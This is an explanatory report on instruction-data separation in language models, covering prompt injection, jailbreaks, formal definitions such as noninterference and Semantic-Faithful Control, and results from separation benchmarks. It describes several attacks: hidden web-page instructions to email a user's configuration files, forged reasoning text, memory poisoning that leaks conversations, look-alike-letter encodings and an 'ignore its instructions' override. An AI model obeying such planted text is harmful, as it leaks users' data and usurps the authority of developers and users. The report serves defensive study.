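# Whether Aligned Language Models Keep Instructions Separate from Data under Adversarial Input

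## Instructions, data and the decisions a model makes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In this report, "aligned" means only that a model has been trained in this way.

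Companies connect aligned models to email accounts, files, payment services and the web, so much of the text these models process comes from strangers. The developer who writes an assistant's standing instructions is entitled to direct it, and those instructions are trusted. A web page the assistant loads is untrusted input, because its author has no such entitlement and may be an adversary. A model has instruction-data separation if it can process text supplied as data without that text acting as an instruction. Researchers have defined this property formally in several ways, some much stronger than others. Whether aligned models have it depends partly on how they process text.

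### A request to summarise a web page

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a fake council page about bin collections that he put online to test his own AI system. The page listed the collection days and an annual price of £52. It also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that loaded it. Five were hidden from human visitors, for example in white text on a white background or in an element one pixel wide. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise this page.

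The assistant's software fetches the page and extracts its text. Extractors like those Saxton tried ignore the styling that hides words from people, so four of his six instructions came through as ordinary page text, like the collection days.

The software now has at least three pieces of text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the page. It joins them using a chat template, a fixed format for turning a conversation into one sequence. In the template OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of a special marker, a header naming a role, another marker, the content and a closing marker. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The council page has the tool role because a program fetched it. The template ends with an unfinished assistant message, which the model continues.

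The markers and role names together are the role tags. They are part of the text, even though they appear to separate the messages from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the markers as reserved vocabulary entries, delimiters that a model learns to parse. A model learns what a marker means only through training, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that each model family has its own markers for the same role.

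Next, the software cuts the whole sequence into tokens, which OpenAI (2025) defines in its Model Spec as units such as a word or a piece of a word. Every token, like every marker, has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. It uses the same table for the entire sequence, so the word "you" gets the same embedding in the developer's prompt as in a line that a stranger hid on the council page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, stress that nothing in the embedding records who wrote the word. Models also use each token's position, but position does not reliably show who wrote it.

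The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, each position in the sequence has its own vector, the hidden state, which starts out as the embedding of a single token and gradually takes in the context. Attention moves information between positions. For a given position, the model computes a weight for that position and each one before it, multiplies a transformed copy of each hidden state by its weight, and adds the results. When the model is about to produce the price, the developer's prompt, the user's question and the council page all go into the same sum. The weights depend on the content, so the positions holding "£52" may get a large weight, and so may a hidden line a little further down that says the subscription is free.

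That sum also includes role tags. The hidden states of the page's words can pick up information from the tag in front of them that they belong to a tool result. Pant and colleagues write that embedding erases the difference between instructions and data. This is right for the lookup table but too strong for the layers above it, where a trace of the source can reappear. They cover those layers with a separate assumption. Nothing in the architecture forces later computation to use this trace to keep instructions and data separate.

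The model converts the last layer's hidden state at the end of the sequence into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the calculation again, producing the summary one token at a time.

### What alignment training adds

A model that has only been pretrained will continue any text in any plausible direction. Given the council page, it might produce a summary or more of the page's text. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on text laid out as conversations, so that they produce only the assistant's side. Further training makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request, and more likely to summarize a page that demands an email instead of writing the email.

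OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they intend their models to treat instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of instructions, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers and users. Tool outputs and quoted text are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them directly. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

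All of this training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the embeddings, the attention and everything after them. It doesn't add a barrier between the page and the rest of the sequence. A well-trained model still processes both in the same calculation, which usually gives the right result. Most of the argument about prompt injection is about how reliable that calculation is.

### Control decisions

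A control decision is an output that determines what happens next. Most tokens in a summary are not control decisions, because they only add to the text. Pant and colleagues list four kinds of control decision: refusing or complying, calling a tool, choosing which policy or procedure applies to a request, and writing to the memory that an assistant keeps between conversations. The control-relevant computation consists of the hidden states that causally affect a control decision.

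The standard design has no separate component that makes these decisions. In OpenAI's published template, the model generates a tool call as text, consisting of a header that names the function, the details of the call, and a special token that signals the surrounding software to stop generation and run the call. The software then adds the result to the conversation as a tool message and runs the model again on the whole sequence. Whether the assistant sends an email therefore depends on whether the model generates the tokens for that call. Developers can add a check outside the model that blocks the call, but the security then comes from the check rather than the model.

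In five of his six instructions, Saxton asked the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, or start another agent. Each of these requires a control decision. The sixth, to report that the subscription was free, doesn't require one and would only produce a bad summary. An attack can do more damage when the assistant has access to more tools. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails or process payments as a high-impact target.

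A single bad write to a model's memory can outlast the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse two kinds of attack on control decisions, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input written by a user that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model obeys text of low authority as if it had higher authority. An outsider typically writes this text, as with the hidden line on the council page, and the model treats it as if it had the authority of the user or the developer. In such cases, the victim is usually the user.

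Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, which is whether an application has joined a trusted string to an untrusted one. By that test, someone who types a harmful request into a model with no developer's prompt may be jailbreaking it, but is not performing prompt injection.

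Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. This is a prompt injection because the user usurps the developer's authority, though safety training hardly forbids selling a cheap car. OpenAI calls this kind of injection direct and reserves "indirect" for instructions that arrive through a tool, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) also count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt or the model's own earlier replies.

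Adversarial suffixes are strings found by search and appended to a request. They are best known as a jailbreaking technique, but they are also relevant to prompt injection, because a model produces refusals and tool calls through the same kind of calculation. For the question of separation, that shared calculation matters more than whether an attack is called a jailbreak or an injection.

### Code and data in one memory

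Computer security has faced a similar problem. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, a design named after John von Neumann. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies input that a faulty program writes past the space set aside for it, and the processor executes the attacker's data as code. Pant and colleagues argue that language models have a corresponding weakness, and point out that containing the original weakness took roughly three decades and many layers of defence. One layer was the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops the processor from running the contents of a marked region of memory. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. The fix was to send the command and the user's text to the database separately.

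The comparison with SQL injection helps explain the cause of prompt injection but is a poor guide to fixing it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database already handles commands and stored values differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Training it to prioritize instructions, or marking which text is data, is an attempt to add the distinction, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

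The comparison also fails in a more basic way. A processor loses nothing by leaving an attacker's bytes unexecuted, but an assistant cannot summarise the council page unless the page affects its answer. Pant and colleagues accept this, and note that banning all influence from untrusted input would rule out ordinary question answering. Even control decisions should sometimes depend on untrusted text. Whether a model refuses should depend on what the user asks for, and if the user wants a reminder for bin day, the model has to take the details of the tool call from the page.

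Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions on a page. In another Model Spec example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered. OpenAI wants the assistant to question the suspicious steps before doing anything. Other pages contain attack text for innocent reasons. When Google scanned the public web for prompt injections, many of the results were research papers and security articles on the subject, which an assistant should also be able to summarise. A no-execute bit for language models would have to let the model use text as information without following it as commands, but in the standard architecture both arrive through the same input.

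### Three claims about untrusted text

"The model does not separate instructions from data" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another. In the example of the assistant summarising the council page, the control decision is whether to email the user's configuration files to a stranger, which the assistant should not do.

The weakest claim is that the page influences this decision, meaning that it changes the control-relevant computation, even slightly. For example, altering £52 to £53 on the page might raise the probability of a token that begins an email call from one in a billion to two in a billion. No email would be sent, and no user would notice. Influence of this sort is close to a by-product of attention, and an assistant could not summarise pages without some of it.

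A stronger claim is that some page flips the decision, so that the model sends the email. One working example proves this for the model tested. Ye and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent with command-line access and a local file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the file. Plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models. Pages that flip the decision therefore exist, and they are not hard to write for these models.

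The strongest claim is that untrusted text typically changes the model's decision. Popular accounts easily end up making this claim. An article in Mint, for example, describes a document with a planted order to copy the user's hard drive and send it to an attacker, and says the model is likely to comply. The 0–2% results for plain injections are evidence against the claim. The 70% result would not establish it either, because every page in that experiment was written to cause the upload, so the rate is very little guide to how models respond to pages in general.

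The mathematical form of "typically" is "generically", which means true in all cases except a negligible set. The word has no definite meaning until someone specifies the cases. Pant and colleagues apply it to settings of a model's weights, to exclude exceptional settings in which the contribution of untrusted text always cancels out before it reaches a control decision. This assumption is reasonable and supports the claim about influence, but it doesn't establish what share of all the pages an assistant might load would make it send the email.

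## What separation would mean

A model can meet one definition of instruction-data separation and fail another, as an ordinary email can show. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up Phi-3-medium as an email assistant. The system prompt told it to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague called Daniel, who was planning a team-building event, asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The model called the function for sending email. Daniel was writing to the user and wasn't attacking anyone, but the model carried out his request as if the user had made it.

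The model clearly failed here, but it is harder to define separation so that it rules out this failure and still lets the assistant use the email.

### Noninterference

The oldest definition comes from research on computers that many people use at once. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted to state a security policy separately from the machine that has to satisfy it. Under their definition, a group of users G does not interfere with a user v if nothing G does has any effect on what v sees. To make this exact, let w be a sequence of commands from various users, let out<sub>v</sub>(w) be what v sees after the machine has run w, and let P<sub>G</sub>(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with v if, for every w,

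$$\mathrm{out}_v(w) = \mathrm{out}_v(P_G(w)).$$

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes this as an experiment in which G has interfered if v can tell from the outputs whether G's commands were in the sequence. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If G's commands for creating and changing the file must not interfere with v, then v must always be told that the file does not exist, even after G has created it.

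In the email case, Daniel takes the place of G, and the control decision takes the place of what v sees. The notation of Pant and colleagues is convenient here. Let s be the trusted instructions, u the untrusted input and s‖u the sequence that joins them. The model assigns a probability to each thing it might do next, and Y(s‖u) is the whole distribution. Π<sub>ctrl</sub>Y(s‖u) is the part that concerns control decisions, for example a 3% chance of calling the email function and a 97% chance of not calling it. Noninterference then means that for every s, and every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′,

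$$\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\|u) = \Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\|u').$$

Goguen and Meseguer delete the outsider's contribution, whereas this version replaces it with a different one. The two conditions are equivalent, because if every email has the same effect as an empty one, all emails have the same effect.

Noninterference is too strong a requirement for a model that must answer questions about data. Suppose the protected output is everything the assistant writes, and the user asks for the date of Daniel's event. One version of the email gives 12 June and another gives 19 June. Noninterference requires the same distribution of answers for both. The probabilities of answering "12 June" and "19 June" add up to at most 100%, so for at least one of the emails the assistant is right no more than half the time.

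The right tool call can also depend on untrusted text, as with the reminder for bin day, so the definition still fails even if only control decisions are protected.

Ordinary programs have a similar problem. Sabelfeld and Myers point out in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* that noninterference forbids any flow of information from secret inputs to public outputs, but a password check has to release some, because rejecting a guess reveals that the guess is not the password.

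The usual remedy is to permit certain flows and forbid the rest. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, do this for agents. Let O be a text that an adversary has chosen, O<sub>0</sub> a harmless text, and Bad a forbidden event, such as an unauthorised email. L(O) is the information that the application's policy allows the agent to take from O. Slightly simplified, their condition is

$$\bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}\mid O]-\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}\mid O_0]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{whenever } L(O)=L(O_0).$$

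The adversary's text may raise the chance of the forbidden event by at most a small tolerance ε. This condition is much closer to what a developer wants, but most of the difficulty is now in defining L. If L(O) is the full text of Daniel's email, no other email has the same L, so the condition never applies. L has to drop the request and keep the date, and a procedure that could do this reliably for any email would already separate instructions from data. Alpay and Alpay avoid this problem in their experiments by planting exact marker strings and checking whether the strings appear in the output. They accept that passing such a test does not certify the general property.

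### The separation score

Zverev and colleagues let data affect the output, and measure whether an instruction has a different effect depending on where it stands. They treat a model g as having two inputs, an instruction s and data d. They also use a probe x, a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\bigl(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\bigr).$$

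Here g(s, x+d) is the model's distribution over outputs when the probe is in the data, and g(s+x, d) is the distribution when the probe is in the instruction. 𝒟 is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. 𝔼 is the average over tasks, data and probes drawn from a population p.

A model that joins its two inputs into one string gives the same result both times and scores zero. In the email case, the score is high if the model follows the request for a reply when the developer makes it but not when Daniel does. The model can still mention Daniel's request in its summary, which noninterference would forbid if the summary were a protected output.

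Under this definition, a model that ignored its system prompt and obeyed every email would also score high, because the probe would still have different effects in the two places. The version that Zverev and colleagues compute fixes this problem.

Zverev and colleagues need a separate version because nobody can evaluate the formula directly. The population p is unknown, the set of possible outputs is far too large, and many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. So they give each probe a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model follows the probe and very unlikely otherwise. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", which a model that only analyses the sentiment is very unlikely to produce.

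For item i, let w<sub>i</sub> be the witness, y<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> the output with the probe in the instruction, and y<sub>i</sub><sup>D</sup> the output with the probe in the data. The empirical score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}(g)=\frac{\text{number of items with } w_i\in y_i^{I}\text{ and } w_i\notin y_i^{D}}{\text{number of items with } w_i\in y_i^{I}}.$$

The separation score is the share of probes the model ignores when they appear in the data, out of those it follows when they appear in the instruction. Zverev and colleagues also report a utility score, the share of all probes that the model follows when they appear in the instruction.

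Their dataset, SEP (for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 items. They wrote 30 tasks by hand, used GPT-4 to expand these into 300 subtasks with matching texts, and added 100 handwritten pairs of probe and witness. Some probes include phrases that mark them as urgent. They randomly placed each probe at the start or end of the text, so that a model's bias toward early or late instructions would not distort the result.

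Zverev and colleagues tested nine models that were current in 2024. These are the percentage scores for six of them, first with the texts placed plainly in the system prompt and user message, then with the best of several prompt templates, most of which explicitly identify the data.

| Model | Separation, plain | Utility, plain | Separation, best template | Utility, best template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
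| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 36.7 | 92.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 86.0 | 49.8 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 86.2 |

GPT-4's plain score means that it followed roughly 7,600 probes in the system prompt and also followed about 6,000 of those when they appeared in the data. The models had no dedicated place for data, so Zverev and colleagues put it in the user's message. Users are entitled to give instructions, so a chatbot that answers a user's question about crows has arguably done its job. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3% with a template that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. GPT-4 had also written much of the dataset, which Zverev and colleagues warn may have helped it. Even so, it followed about 400 probes that it had been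 told not to follow.

Gemma-2B's high plain score overstates how well it separates instructions from data, because the model followed only 36.7% of the probes even when they were given as instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models often ignore a probe in the data because they can't manage two tasks at once. Fine-tuning showed a similar trade-off, raising the seven open models' average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowering their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

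Researchers have since tested newer models on the SEP items, though they have not always computed the same score. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models to follow instructions, using an ordinary public dataset. With a standard architecture, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.8% and Qwen3 8B scored 45.3%. With a rotation that gives data tokens different embeddings, Qwen3 8B scored 71.4%. None of these are the chat models that people use. Llama 2 7B scored 68.7% after this training, compared with 44.3% or 62.6% in the earlier tests, so the score depends heavily on the tuning and the prompt.

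Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, tested Qwen3.6-27B without any added defence. It followed 82.2% of probes placed at the end of the data and 72.0% of those placed at the start. These are attack success rates over all items, because Peng and colleagues did not also test the model with the probes in the instruction. If the model would follow nearly every probe placed there, its separation scores would be around 18% and 28%. The results fit Zverev and colleagues' conjecture that larger models and more training data would not solve the problem by themselves, although one mid-sized model is weak evidence.

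Peng and colleagues also found the witness method unreliable, because a witness can appear inside a longer word or in a sentence where the model quotes the probe without following it. They therefore used witnesses only to select candidates, and counted an attack as successful only if two other language models, asked three times each, agreed every time. They checked 300 of the resulting labels by hand and agreed with all of them.

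A deeper limitation is that answering a trivia question, such as what a group of crows is called, is not a control decision. A model might answer stray questions like this and still decline to send an email for a stranger. Peng and colleagues also ran the same undefended model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, and it made the attacker's tool call in 26.7% of cases. The set-ups differ in several ways, including that the AgentDojo runs repeated the user's request, so the gap between the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the control decision. The gap is still a good reason not to read a SEP score as the chance of a harmful action.

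### Semantic-Faithful Control

Pant and colleagues go back to the equation for noninterference and restrict the inputs it covers. A model has Semantic-Faithful Control if, for all trusted instructions s and all untrusted inputs u and u′,

$$u \equiv_{\mathrm{sem}} u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\|u)=\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\|u').$$

The relation ≡<sub>sem</sub> holds between texts that express the same content, as far as that content matters to the application. Under this definition, an email can affect the decision only through its meaning, not through how the sender encoded it. This avoids the main objection to noninterference because it allows the assistant to send different replies to different requests from Daniel when the user tells it to reply the way Daniel asks.

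The definition now depends on which texts count as equivalent. It becomes noninterference again if all texts are equivalent, and every model satisfies it if each text is equivalent only to itself. Pant and colleagues choose a relation between these extremes, under which two texts are equivalent if they differ only by changes such as look-alike characters, base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits) or added meaningless strings. They count adversarial suffixes as meaningless strings, which is open to dispute.

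The right relation also depends on the task. A spelling mistake doesn't matter when the user wants an email summarized, but it does when they want it proofread. Sometimes the encoding is evidence about whether a request is legitimate. Few honest colleagues write their requests in base64, so it would be sensible for an assistant to ask the user for confirmation before acting on such a request. Under the relation that Pant and colleagues chose, the assistant would then violate Semantic-Faithful Control unless it treated the same request in plain English exactly the same way.

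A model that obeys every request in every email, however the sender words it, also satisfies the definition, though most people would call that a total failure. The definition allows this because an email with a request differs in meaning from one without, so the model may treat them differently. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement for agents, which is defensible, but a model that meets it could still have no protection against prompt injection.

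### Equal probabilities or equal decisions

The equation compares probabilities, so the smallest change in them breaks it, even one that no user would ever notice. A weaker version compares decisions. Let δ(s‖u) be the control decision that the model is most likely to make. The requirement is then

$$u \equiv_{\mathrm{sem}} u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \delta(s\|u)=\delta(s\|u').$$

Influence is enough to violate the version with equal probabilities. Only a flip violates the version with equal decisions.

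Pant and colleagues' formal definition requires equal probabilities, but they judge their results by whether the decisions are equal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules on refusing, then combined an investment question with five kinds of injection, such as a fake message from an administrator. Both models refused the harmful part every time, although the length and framing of their answers changed. Pant and colleagues conclude that there was no direct violation because the decision to refuse stayed the same. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so the outputs could not show whether the probability of refusing had changed. The definition probably does not cover these cases anyway, since an investment question combined with a fake administrator's message hardly means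 the same as the question on its own.

Neither version is quite what a developer needs. Software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the probability of sending the email rises from 0.1% to 49%, the most likely decision stays the same, but the assistant sends the email almost half the time. A rise from 49.9% to 50.1% changes the most likely decision but makes almost no practical difference. A tolerance like the ε of Alpay and Alpay handles both cases better, though someone has to choose its size.

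### Daniel's email under each definition

The table compares three hypothetical assistants whose developer has told them to summarise emails and not to act on requests in them. The control decision is whether to send the reply that Daniel wants. The upper rows give invented probabilities of sending it, and the lower rows give verdicts that apply only to these emails.

| | Compliant model | Brittle model | Steady model |
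|---|---|---|---|
| Email without the request | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Email with the request in plain letters | 98% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Email with the request in look-alike letters | 98% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Request in the system prompt | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| **Noninterference** | fails | fails | fails |
| **Separation score, plain letters** | 2% | 99% | 99.8% |
| **Semantic-Faithful Control, equal probabilities** | passes | fails | fails |
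| **Semantic-Faithful Control, equal decisions** | passes | fails | passes |

For the separation score, the witness is sending the reply. The compliant model sends it 98% of the time when the request is in the email, so its score is 2%.

Most developers would choose the steady model, but it fails noninterference and the strict form of Semantic-Faithful Control because of differences of a tenth of a percentage point. The compliant model does whatever strangers ask, yet it passes both forms of Semantic-Faithful Control. The brittle model gets an excellent separation score because the test contains only plain letters, but an attacker who tries look-alike letters will usually succeed. Here, a separation score and the equal-decisions test would together identify the steady model, but neither would be enough alone.

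### Averages, worst cases and hidden states

The brittle model does well on average and badly in the worst case. Peng and colleagues' figures show the same effect on a real model. Single plain probes succeeded 72.0% or 82.2% of the time, but when the researchers tried six forms of attack on each item and counted the item if any of them worked, the rate rose to 99.4%. Noninterference and Semantic-Faithful Control cover every possible input, so a single counterexample refutes them, however rare such inputs are. A separation score measures a frequency, but only for the items in the test, and every item in SEP contains a probe, unlike most web pages and emails.

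These definitions all concern outputs, but separation can also be defined by the hidden states that produce them. The strictest internal definition would require every hidden state in the control-relevant computation to stay the same regardless of the untrusted text. A model that met this condition would also satisfy noninterference for its control decisions, since it computes them from those states. The reverse does not hold, because different hidden states can lead to the same output. A weaker internal property is that a simple classifier can tell from a token's hidden state whether the token belongs to the instruction or the data. Zverev and colleagues train such a classifier in the ASIDE work. A model could do well on this test and still follow instructions in the data, because hidden states can carry information that the model doesn't use in its decision.

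| | Output-level | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| **Average-case** | Separation score: over a set of items, how often a probe that works in the instruction fails in the data | Source classification: over a set of texts, how often a classifier can tell from the hidden states which tokens are data |
| **Worst-case** | Noninterference: no untrusted text changes the probabilities of the control decisions. Semantic-Faithful Control: no change of encoding that keeps the meaning changes those probabilities or, in the weaker version, the decision | Internal noninterference: no untrusted text changes the hidden states that determine the control decisions |

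## How untrusted text reaches the decision

Noninterference and the strict form of Semantic-Faithful Control both require certain control probabilities to stay exactly the same when the untrusted text changes. Whether a standard model could satisfy them depends mostly on what it computes at the position where the answer begins.

### The last position before the answer

The chat template adds a few tokens after the user's message. At the last of these tokens, the model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models rely on these closing tokens to refuse. Removing the tokens from prompts containing harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 (8B), from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 (7B) and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 (7B).

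Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, but Zhao and colleagues' comparison of hidden states supports the same conclusion. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

The developer's software writes the template tokens, so they count as trusted. Their embeddings are the same for every user, but their hidden states in the higher layers vary because attention has mixed the user's request into them. A trusted position can therefore hold a state that depends heavily on untrusted text.

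Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the decision to refuse can occur at any point in that reasoning. For these models, the calculation below therefore matters at every position where the model generates text, not only the first.

### Trusted and untrusted sums

Let c be the position where the answer begins. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. In each head, the model computes a query vector from the hidden state at c, and a key vector from the hidden state at every position j up to and including c. The dot product of the query and the key is a score, e<sub>j</sub>. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

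$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_i \exp(e_i)}.$$

The head then multiplies each hidden state h<sub>j</sub> by a learned matrix W<sub>V</sub>, weights the results and adds them. Pant and colleagues split this sum by who wrote the token at each position. With T for the trusted positions and U for the untrusted ones, the output of the head is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_j W_V h_j}_{\text{trusted}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_j W_V h_j}_{\text{untrusted}}.$$

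The model adds the outputs of its attention heads to the state already at c, passes the result through a small feed-forward network, and repeats both steps in the next layer.

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose there are only two positions, a developer's instruction with a score of 6 and a word from a web page with a score of 0. The instruction gets a weight of 0.9975 and the word gets 0.0025.

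Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that every attention weight is at least e<sup>−δ</sup>/n, where n is the number of positions and δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They measured this gap in two of Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the 2B model the average gap was 5.69. With that gap, a page that fills 1,000 of 4,000 positions gets at least 0.08% of a head's weight, and it may get far more. The widest gap in the 7B model was 32.74, which lowers the minimum for the same page to about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. A contribution that small would normally be lost in rounding.

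### Control-path exposure

Pant and colleagues state as a theorem that if the untrusted positions have a total weight above zero at some control-relevant position and layer, then untrusted content enters a computation that affects the control decision. They call this control-path exposure, and the proof follows almost directly from the second sum. They add that any useful standard decoder meets the condition, because it has to be able to use the untrusted text.

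Sorting the positions by author understates how much the page affects the decision. The trusted sum includes the template tokens that follow the page, and their states already contain information from it. Only the positions before the page contain none, because attention never draws on later positions.

The page also reduces the attention weight on the developer's prompt. In the example with two positions, adding nine page words with a score of 0 would reduce the instruction's weight from 0.9975 to 0.976, even if the page's vectors summed to zero. Ordinary text has a mild effect, but some adversarial suffixes take much of the attention.

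But a word can have some weight and still have no effect, because the contributions of two words can cancel or a later layer can discard them. Pant and colleagues therefore assume that the contributions do not always cancel. From this they argue that any change untrusted text makes to a control-relevant state also changes the control probabilities, except for a negligible set of changes. They treat these changes as directions in a continuous space of hidden states, but real texts consist of tokens and reach only isolated points in that space. A result about almost all directions could therefore fail at every point a text can reach. A theorem that fixes the texts and varies the model's weights doesn't have this problem.

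### Different prompts give different hidden states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chat models, are injective with probability one, meaning that every two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last position. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, as is usual, and trains the model for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

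"Almost all" refers to the model's weights. For any weights outside the negligible set, the conclusion holds for every pair of prompts up to the maximum length, including two copies of the council page, one giving the price as £52 and the other as £53.

The proof starts with two fixed prompts, a and b. Let θ stand for all the weights and r(a; θ) for the last hidden state after prompt a. Define

$$F(\theta)=\lVert r(a;\theta)-r(b;\theta)\rVert^2.$$

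F is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same state. Each component of the model, including attention and normalisation, is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means a convergent power series gives its values near any point. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so F is too.

A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. F is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.

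One choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the construction switches off most of the network, so the final state is just the last token's embedding plus a code for its position. Otherwise, it sets one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. The weights that make a and b collide therefore have no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the colliding weights for all pairs together also have no volume, and randomly initialized weights avoid them with probability one.

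Nikolaou and colleagues show that the trained weights also fall outside the colliding set with probability one. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but, outside another negligible set, cannot flatten it into a region with no volume.

They also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, made about 5 billion comparisons, and found none. They then tried every possible next token for the ten prompts that came closest to colliding, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

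### Activation functions, experts and rounding

The proof requires every component to be real-analytic. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic because it is zero for all negative inputs but not everywhere, so the rigidity argument fails for models that use it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) therefore excludes these models from its formal results. This exclusion matters little for current models, since Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known ones and found that all use real-analytic activation functions.

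That survey covers only activation functions, but several of the 18 models, including Mixtral and Qwen3MoE, are mixture-of-experts models. In these, a router sends each token to the few subnetworks ("experts") that score highest for it. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap one for the other and make the output jump. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes jumps caused by changes in the input, and *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) describes jumps caused by changes in the router's weights. A function with jumps is not real-analytic. Different prompts probably still give different states in these models, because the function is still real-analytic between jumps, but a proof would have to show this within each region between jumps.

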